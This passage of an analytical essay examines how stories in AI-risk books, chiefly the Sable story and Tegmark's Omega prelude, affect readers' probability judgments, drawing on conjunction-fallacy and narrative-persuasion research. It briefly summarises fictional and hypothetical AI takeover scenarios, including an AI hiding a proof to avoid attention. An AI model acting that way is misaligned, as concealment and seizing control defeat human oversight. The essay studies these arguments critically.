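The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman spelled out "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" for a new group, and 57 percent still rated the combination higher. People may also use "probable" loosely, to mean something like "believable", so the researchers left the word out of another test. They offered students $25 if a colour sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The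 longer sequence can never win unless the shorter one wins too, but it has a more natural-looking share of greens, and 65 percent of those playing for real money chose it.

Training in statistics made the mistake less common. On one version of the Linda problem, 82 percent of ordinary undergraduates made it, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Practising doctors, despite their medical knowledge, made the same mistake 91 percent of the time when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

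The experiments most similar to the books on AI asked people to forecast events. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14 percent. Another group gave a suspension of relations together with a Russian invasion of Poland 0.47 percent. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged, but the second group's estimate was more than three times the first's. Similarly, students gave a flood that drowns over a thousand people in North America a 2.2 percent chance when no cause was given, and 3.1 percent when the flood was said to be caused by an earthquake in California.

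Each participant in these two experiments saw only one version. Readers of the Sable story are in a similar position, because they follow Sable from one event to the next and seldom stop to compare the story with the bare claim that an AI will somehow take over.

Causes and motives seem to be especially persuasive details. In another problem, students ranked how likely the police were to find various things while investigating a businessman, Mr P. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent thought it more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the possibility included a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police", although he might have killed the employee for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive is most persuasive when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing that comes to mind.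 Novelists look for the same kind of motive. Sable hides a proof because it would attract attention, which meets all three conditions.

The Istanbul result has two possible explanations, however. The forecasters who read about Poland may have estimated too high, or those who didn't may have estimated too low because they couldn't think of anything that would make the two countries break off relations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the story about Poland partly corrected an underestimate.

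### Eight steps and ten routes

Suppose a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8⁸ ≈ 17 percent.

Tegmark's prelude has about eight steps. The team keeps its secret, the AI improves itself within hours, its odd jobs earn money, the films sell, the inventions work, viewers trust the news channels, the right candidates win, and governments give way. A reader who finds each step quite believable may think the same of the whole story, even though it is much more likely that at least one step would fail than that all of them would happen as told.

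But 17 percent is the chance of that story, and its ending could come about in other ways. Suppose there are ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with only a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

A critic could fairly call each of the ten stories improbable, and people should still be very worried.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the Sable story by sketching three other ways it could have begun, on the companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the first, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a new kind of AI. In the second, progress stalls for years and people decide the boom is over, until researchers who kept tinkering find a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough. People patch the AIs' odd behaviour well enough, until on an ordinary Tuesday the AIs, acting together, can push humanity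 aside.

The 40 percent figure is correct only if the ten routes are independent. Suppose instead that all ten require some shared condition, such as AIs having goals that nobody intended. The table keeps each route's overall chance at 5 percent and changes only the chance of the shared condition.

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance of at least one route |
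|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

All three of the alternative openings need AIs that want something people did not intend and that become strong enough to get it. Their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that shared condition. This limit doesn't weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case if the condition is nearly certain, as they believe. But if its chance is 10 percent, even a hundred different stories that depend on it can't raise the total above 10 percent.

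A critic who counts the steps in one story therefore has to show that the ending depends on them. Gary Marcus was right that the Sable story strings together improbable events, but the version that ends on a Tuesday doesn't include the failed alarm, for example. The authors have to show that their routes are really different, that each has a meaningful chance of happening, and that whatever the routes share is likely. More stories could help with the first two, but only the arguments in Part I of the book can establish the third.

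A fairer critic would count only the conditions that every route to disaster requires. Kraus's review in Lawfare comes close, with three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. If each has an 80 percent chance of turning out badly, given that the ones before it did, the chance of disaster is about 51 percent. That is a terrible risk, but it isn't the near certainty in the book's title. To be 95 percent sure of disaster, someone would have to be more than 98 percent sure on each question, on average.

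### When counting steps goes wrong

Yudkowsky calls the critics' mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his example, from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and so put his overall chance at 2 percent. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chances at 74 percent.

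Yudkowsky sees three errors in arguments of this kind. People forget that whatever got someone through the early stages will probably help with the later ones. They overlook ways of reaching the end without passing every stage. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 percent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work on these grounds. Kaufman replied that he had allowed for the earlier stages and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, because multiplying the probabilities is correct if they are the right ones.

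A dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how hard it is to choose them. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five things that must all go wrong. People build superintelligent agents (90 percent), ordinary training fails to align them (30 percent), better methods also fail (30 percent), no near miss frightens people into shutting the AIs down (40 percent), and the AIs are able to defeat humanity (80 percent). Multiplying these gives

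0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent.

The blogger called even this risk insanely high. Harms accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy, but the blogger knew about the fallacy and said that each figure already assumed that the earlier failures had happened.

It is hard to fully assume the earlier stages when estimating the later ones. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thought, and better methods are more likely to fail too. A world that has reached the fourth stage may also handle warnings badly. Raising the third and fourth figures to 60 percent triples the total, to about 8 percent. Harms adds that the list leaves out other routes to catastrophe, including people using an obedient AI to commit a horrific act, which the blogger had separately estimated at 8 percent. To show that the method can also produce alarming numbers, Harms imagines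 giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds cautious but implies a 63 percent chance that everyone dies.

People who list routes can go wrong in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. If the ten routes above each had a chance of 2 percent instead of 5, the total would be about 18 percent instead of 40. Usually a speaker gives no numbers and says only that things could go wrong in many ways, so listeners have nothing to check.

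It is also unclear how a list of routes affects an audience. Tversky and Koehler reported in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge an event more probable when the ways it could happen are spelled out, and less probable when the alternatives are. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore probably right that ten stories would convince more people than one, but ten stories about survival should also have an effect, whether or not they were any good. Carlson and Yates found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (1989) that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, apparently because they average them. If readers do this with scenarios, adding a weak story to a strong one could leave them less worried than the strong one would alone.

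Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people are biased towards scenarios in which a plan succeeds. Success makes a good scenario because it follows a series of likely steps, while a plan can fail in many unlikely ways that no single story covers. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have readers follow Sable's plan in the Sable story, so readers may not think of everything that could go wrong for Sable. If the story followed Galvanic's safety plan instead, readers might be too confident in the company.

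### The authors' own warnings

Two of these writers had warned that stories can distort people's sense of risk long before they wrote their books. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed that people suffer from a "good-story bias". Much of what they know about the future comes from films and novels, so events that make a good plot seem familiar and therefore realistic. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nobody takes its place. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. He advised people to believe more in boring possibilities and less in dramatic ones.

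Bostrom offered this as a supposition, and he considered the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. He thought that correcting for the bias might make extinction as a whole look more likely. But a future in which nothing terrible happens also has little plot, so correcting for the bias should make that future look more likely too.

In *Burdensome Details*, one of two essays he wrote on the subject in 2007, Yudkowsky discussed the Istanbul experiment and advised readers to take each detail of a forecast separately and ask how anyone knows it. If somebody predicts that China will refuse to sign a treaty and a war fought with nanotechnology will follow, readers should ask why it would be China. A commenter on the September essay suggested a plausible reason why people find detailed stories more likely. When somebody accuses a neighbour, being able to give the time and place is a sign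 of truthfulness. Such details help people judge a witness, who must either remember or invent them, but they don't make a scenario more credible, because everyone knows the writer invented them.

The second essay, from October, was about treating fiction as evidence. MinibearRex (2011) summarized the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected for a story. Yudkowsky observed that a character may be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" and has to choose what happens. He mocked the alternative by imagining a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. He thought viewers of *The Terminator* treated it more like a case from history, something that had happened on another planet and might happen here. He did not think they took it for a prophecy, since they didn't hide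 in shelters on the date of its nuclear war.

### Do the books follow this advice?

Russell's book is least affected by this problem because its comparisons are too short to include many steps. Bostrom's fable has few events and no ending, so there are few probabilities to multiply. But it has a lone worrier, Scronkfinkle, whom the crowd ignores, and in disaster films such a character is usually right. By Bostrom's account of the good-story bias, readers should be suspicious of how quickly they side with Scronkfinkle.

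Chapter 4 of *Life 3.0* follows the advice better than the prelude does, because it presents a range of possible futures, while the prelude describes a single one in detail for about 19 pages.

The Sable story is the most interesting case because Yudkowsky, who co-wrote it, also wrote the warnings. He and Soares do much of what he recommended. They deny that the story is a forecast, and in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they warn against fixating too much on one narrative. They also explain many of the story's details separately. Finally, they challenge doubters to write their own story. This fits Yudkowsky's old complaint that other people's fiction stops readers from using their imagination.

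They depart from his advice by settling for details that made the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Tversky and Kahneman's subjects went wrong because what seems plausible can differ from what is probable. These two writers understood this and still chose what would seem plausible. They had a decent reason, since a story explains nothing if nobody can follow it. But they wrote the Sable story to be convincing, and readers should remember that if it persuades them.

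A disclaimer may not help much. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various things kill. People overestimated some causes of death and underestimated others, apparently in part because some are easier to remember or imagine. Telling them to avoid these biases didn't help them do it. Estimating accidental deaths is a different task from reading about Sable, but the result gives little reason to expect one sentence calling a story an illustration to cancel the effect of three chapters.

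### Dangers that nobody has made into a story

Leaving the stories out would also bias readers, because people neglect what nobody has described to them. Engineers use a *fault tree* to sort everything that could go wrong with a system into categories. *Fault trees* reports experiments in which people were quite insensitive to what was missing from such a tree. They also thought a category of failure more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Similarly, a reader who has never come across a believable account of how people could lose control of AI may take not having thought of a way as a sign that there isn't one.

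Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a scenario can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main way of estimating that probability. The Sable story stimulates the imagination well. A reader who had assumed that a program without a body could do no harm learns of several ways it might, and can reasonably become more worried even if none of them is likely to happen as described.

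People may similarly neglect dangers that make poor stories. Harms mentions the possibility that AI gradually disempowers or outcompetes people, or that people give up much of what makes them human in order to keep up. This would be hard to turn into a thriller because it has no dramatic event, such as a machine's escape or a missed alarm. Bostrom's advice would be to take the possibility more seriously for that reason, but it still needs evidence.

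Writers can partly avoid this problem by telling several stories. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives a practical reason to do so, which is that a measure against one disaster can make another more likely. Letting only governments and a few trusted companies use the most powerful models reduces the number of people who can misuse them, but it also concentrates power. Readers might welcome or fear that restriction depending on whether they had read only about Sable or only about the Omegas.

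## Did the stories persuade readers?

Most research on persuasion by story concerns subjects such as cancer screening, smoking and prejudice, not AI. It shows that stories can change people's minds, usually slightly, but it doesn't clearly show that they work better than a plain message with the same content. Researchers have surveyed AI experts and a Harvard audience before and after they read or heard warnings about AI, but neither survey tested the effect of a fable by itself.

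### Lost in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story *narrative transportation*. Transported readers concentrate on the story, picture its scenes and respond emotionally to what happens. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a questionnaire to measure transportation. Readers rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", usually from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* reports that the statements do not all measure one thing, so the average is a little crude. It also reports that the scale works differently for text and for video.

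Readers absorbed in a story should be easier to persuade because they argue back less. A smoker who reads a leaflet about quitting can think of objections to each point, but one who is wondering what will happen to a character has less attention left to do so. In an experiment with 97 people, Green and Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story agreed more with the beliefs it implied. Green and Appel's *Narrative Transportation* (2024) reports the same pattern across 76 articles.

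The pattern alone doesn't show that absorption causes agreement, because somebody who already fears AI may find the Sable story gripping for that reason. To test this, researchers have to change how absorbed readers are. They have mostly managed only to reduce absorption, for instance by asking readers to look out for words that a fourth-grader wouldn't know. Instructing readers to become more absorbed than usual hasn't worked. Favourable reviews do seem to increase absorption, however, so readers who had seen Stephen Fry's praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's parables may have been more absorbed in them.

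### Stories against plain messages

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review of experiments, combined 77 comparisons involving 24,380 people, who had watched or listened to films, television series, radio dramas and podcasts. In 63 comparisons, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. On average, the story moved people toward its message by 0.236 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical audience member would agree with the message more strongly than about 59 percent of those who had not seen or heard the story.

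This effect is modest but real, and earlier work found something similar. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reported correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, and 0.19 for attitudes, or roughly 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations.

The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average of 0.322 in laboratory experiments but only 0.112 in field experiments, and the true figure for the field experiments could be zero. Reading a book at home is more like the field experiments, because nobody is there to make sure the reader finishes the chapter. The effects seemed to last, although they nearly always shrank when researchers followed the same people over time. They averaged 0.268 immediately after the story and 0.199 when researchers waited between a week and two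 years, but those averages came from different experiments.

Bostrom and the others could have made their points without stories, so the more useful comparison is between a story and a plain message. Oschatz and Marker's *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (2020) combines 14 studies that compared the two both immediately and after a delay. Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) covers health messages.

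| Review | Story compared with | Advantage of the story, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message, or an unrelated one | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A plain message with the same content | 0.23, but could be zero |
| Oschatz and Marker | A plain message, immediately afterwards | 0.14 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A plain message, after a delay | 0.16 |
| Shen, Sheer and Li | A plain message about health | 0.13 |

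The estimate in the second row is imprecise. It combines only 14 comparisons, and their results varied so much that the advantage could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The first two rows therefore don't establish that plain messages do nothing, even though they show stories with as large an advantage over a plain message as over no message at all. The estimates of 0.13 to 0.16 are small but more precise.

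These averages also combine different kinds of change. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an advantage for attitudes and intentions, but almost none for beliefs (0.02 immediately afterwards). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) compared stories with statistics rather than with plain messages in general. According to Green and Appel, it found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change intentions. The two reviews disagree about attitudes, but neither found much advantage for stories in changing beliefs. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is a question of belief, so if the pattern holds for AI, a fable might get a worried reader to sign a petition without convincing a doubtful reader that the danger is real.

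It is hard to know how far the pattern holds, since little of the research involved anything like these books. Rahmani and colleagues left out print. Shen, Sheer and Li found no significant effect for printed stories. Oschatz and Marker found an advantage of 0.23 in six studies of print and 0.08 for audio and video, though the difference may be due to chance. In the seven studies that used fiction, the advantage was 0.07, which isn't reliably different from zero. Twelve of their 14 studies were about health.

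Oschatz and Marker estimated that greater absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the story's 0.14 advantage over the plain message, though they warn that the studies were too few for a precise estimate. Still, a high score on the absorption questionnaire is not a good substitute for asking readers what they now believe.

A story can weaken a strong case. *Strategic Storytelling* (Krause and Rucker, 2020) reports an experiment in which 34 percent of participants agreed to give their email address after reading strong facts alone, but only 18 percent did when the same facts were part of a story. The explanation is that a story makes people think less carefully about the facts in it, which makes weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less so. Yudkowsky and Soares usually tell the parable first and argue afterwards, so they may avoid this problem. But if their arguments are as strong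 as they believe, they had less to gain from parables than an author with a weak case.

Stories may help most by attracting and keeping readers. People in several of the experiments enjoyed the story more than the plain version, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories could be a larger and more varied audience. The experiments they reviewed could not test this, because none that compared a story with a plain message let people choose whether to watch or listen. The suggestion fits *Superintelligence* well, since readers who give up during Bostrom's hardest chapter will miss the rest of his argument. Green and Appel add that people generally find stories easier to understand and remember than explanatory prose.

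### What sticks, and what puts readers off

Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that the Sable story is not a forecast. Some of the experiments that Green and Appel describe suggest that such warnings do little. In one, a story about a student who drops out of high school changed what participants believed about why students drop out, even among those who were told that the case was not typical. In another, researchers warned readers that a story might contain errors, but in a later test the readers still repeated a character's claim that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. A third group learned after reading a story that its author had deliberately deceived them. They thought badly of the author but continued to agree with the story.

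But readers are more likely to accept a story's general claims than details that belong to its own world. Green and Appel give the example of a political drama, which may change viewers' opinions about politics without making them think its president is the real one. Similarly, readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may well come away believing that safety alarms tend to fail, though few will expect a company called Galvanic. The disclaimer covers only the particular events, which readers were unlikely to take literally anyway, and not the general lesson, which Yudkowsky and Soares want them to accept.

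Readers are also more likely to believe a statement that affects the plot than one that doesn't, and research that Green and Appel report found this was still true two weeks later. In Tegmark's prelude, for example, the security specialist's warning about computer games leads the Omegas to make films instead. Readers may remember this point about containing an AI better than if Tegmark had mentioned it in passing.

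Bad taste can also make a story less persuasive. People who found a storytelling advertisement corny or oversentimental were less absorbed in it. James Ball's comparison of the parables to a school play may therefore bear on their persuasiveness as well as their style, because readers who wince at a story are probably not being persuaded by it.

In one experiment, a woman's story about the COVID-19 vaccine persuaded African American participants more when she began by doubting the vaccine and then changed her mind than when she favoured it from the beginning. The sceptics in Yudkowsky and Soares's parables tend to scoff until it is too late. A doubtful reader might have found it easier to identify with a sceptic who asked good questions and came round in time.

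The other stories a reader knows can also weaken the effect of a single story. Green and Appel describe research finding that people who watch a lot of television, which contains far more violence than most people's lives, tend to overestimate how common violence is. Readers came to *Life 3.0* after decades of films about killer robots. If repetition has this effect, 19 pages about the Omega Team were unlikely to be enough to make everyone think about software instead.

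### Four texts for AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested warnings about AI on people who work with it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They first rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which about a third agreed with. The study then randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read before rating the statements again. Eighty-seven participants continued past the reading.

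The first text was Russell's essay on myths and "moonshine", Rutherford's word for atomic power. The second was a vivid, emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about other technologies. The fourth, which served as the control, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

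None of the texts had a clear effect. Participants were slightly more worried after reading, but those who had read the *Wired* article responded much like those who had read Aschenbrenner. Participants rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the four. But they could find it convincing and still keep their opinions, perhaps because they already agreed with it or because they had read for less than five minutes.

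Field's result doesn't show that the texts had no effect, because the groups were too small. If the 87 people were divided evenly, about 22 read each text. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.84

standard deviations. That is more than three times the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for a story against no message at all. Asking the same people before and after improves the odds somewhat, but Field could still easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

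The texts also differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of stories. Russell and Aschenbrenner made different arguments in different styles, and Russell co-wrote a textbook that many of the participants had probably used. Field thinks participants responded better to warnings from recognised experts than to alarming scenarios. If so, Russell's reputation may explain his essay's rating.

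Field instead concludes that persuading experts should start with explaining the basic concepts. Sixty-three percent of the participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's two central claims. Those who knew more about it were a little less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Learning about the idea might make people worry, as Field suggests, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to look it up. The correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in participants' answers.

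### An evening at Harvard

The audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* changed their views more than Field's experts did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of that audience on March 11, 2026. Soares summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

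Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

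| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Overall, 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The rise is very unlikely to be chance, because if the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, 29 or more would have gone up only about once in 17,000 tries.

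The change wasn't due to chance, but its cause is unclear because there was no control group. People might have become more worried after any hour spent thinking about extinction, even with a less persuasive speaker. If Field had tested only Aschenbrenner's text, the slight rise in concern afterwards might have looked like the effect of a powerful story, but readers of the *Wired* article responded in much the same way.

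The people at the talk were also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50 percent. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, their median was 5 percent. Forty people at Harvard completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. Some who completed both may have raised their estimates to be agreeable after listening to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also helped write the study, so he was reporting on his own persuasiveness. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems.

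The contrast between newcomers and experts is the most interesting result, but it depends on small groups. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. People also rated their earlier familiarity after the talk, when having just heard several surprising arguments might have made them think they had known very little. If the contrast is real, it suggests that a popular book can do more for people new to the subject than for specialists, which would also fit Field's results. But it might only mean that the specialists had already heard the arguments and made up their minds.

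None of this shows what effect the parables had. People could take part without having read the book, and any effect on those who had read it would already have influenced their answers to the first survey. Those who changed their minds that evening did so after a talk, a long interview and questions from the audience.

### Sales, endorsements and readers' own accounts

Many people bought these books, and *Superintelligence* reached the New York Times bestseller list, which suggests interest in the subject. But some buyers already agreed with Bostrom, and others may not have finished the first chapter. Every copy also contained the fable, so its effect can't be isolated from sales figures.

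Endorsements are even weaker evidence, because publishers ask for them and print the favorable ones. Fry's is unusual in mentioning the parables, but he praised them as explanations, and a reader can understand an argument without accepting it.

Readers who say how a passage affected them are more informative, although few describe a change of mind. Terence Eden thought the sparrow fable should settle the matter, but he didn't say he had ever thought otherwise. The student who found the Omegas a little scary thought the story was believable because of progress in AI, but Tegmark had hoped the story would lead readers to take that progress seriously.

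An experiment on real models, rather than a parable, moved the reviewer for Changing Lanes a little toward Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Steven Levy read their book and still found scenarios like theirs too bizarre. One of Field's experts complained that the text they had read contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others were just as scornful of drawing conclusions from the trend on a graph, so numbers did not automatically persuade them either.

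A handful of comments cannot show how common any reaction was, especially since people who write about a book tend to have strong opinions of it. They also may not know why they changed their minds. A reader might credit the sparrow fable because it is easy to remember, when a duller argument in chapter 7 persuaded them. Another might forget the fable but read the rest of the book more sympathetically because of it.

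### How to test a fable

To find out what a fable does, researchers would need readers whose texts differ only in the fable. The sparrows would be a good choice because the story takes up about a page and the argument makes sense without it. The researchers could take a short chapter on why people should learn to control superintelligence before building it, and give each reader one of five texts at random:

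| Text | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| An unrelated article | How answers change without any warning about AI |
| The fable alone | Whether it persuades people who have been given no reasons |
| The argument alone | Whether the reasons persuade people without a story |
| The fable, then the argument | What the fable adds to the argument |
| Scronkfinkle's advice in plain prose, then the argument | Whether an extra page without birds would do as well |

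The last two groups matter most, because the difference between them would show whether it helps to tell a story instead of making the same point directly. It would probably be small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, the figure that Oschatz and Marker found, each group would need about

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.14)² = 800

people. Five groups would need 4,000, compared with 89 at Harvard.

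Researchers should ask readers for more than an estimate of the risk. They could also ask whether a dangerous AI would have to hate people, and whether Bostrom thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence. If a fable raised concern by leading readers to answer yes to both, it would have persuaded them of things Bostrom does not believe. Asking the same questions again a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

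Another group could read an equally well-written fable with the opposite message, in which the flock stays home to study taming, no owl ever comes, and a hard winter kills most of the sparrows. If this fable reduced readers' worry as much as Bostrom's increased it in others, the change in either group would be evidence of good storytelling, not of good reasons. The experiment would also need several fables on each side, since a result from one pair might depend on how well those two were written.

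Finally, some readers should be free to stop whenever they like, as they are at home. If starting with the sparrow fable led more of them to finish the argument, the fable could persuade more people overall even if it made the argument no more convincing to those who finished.
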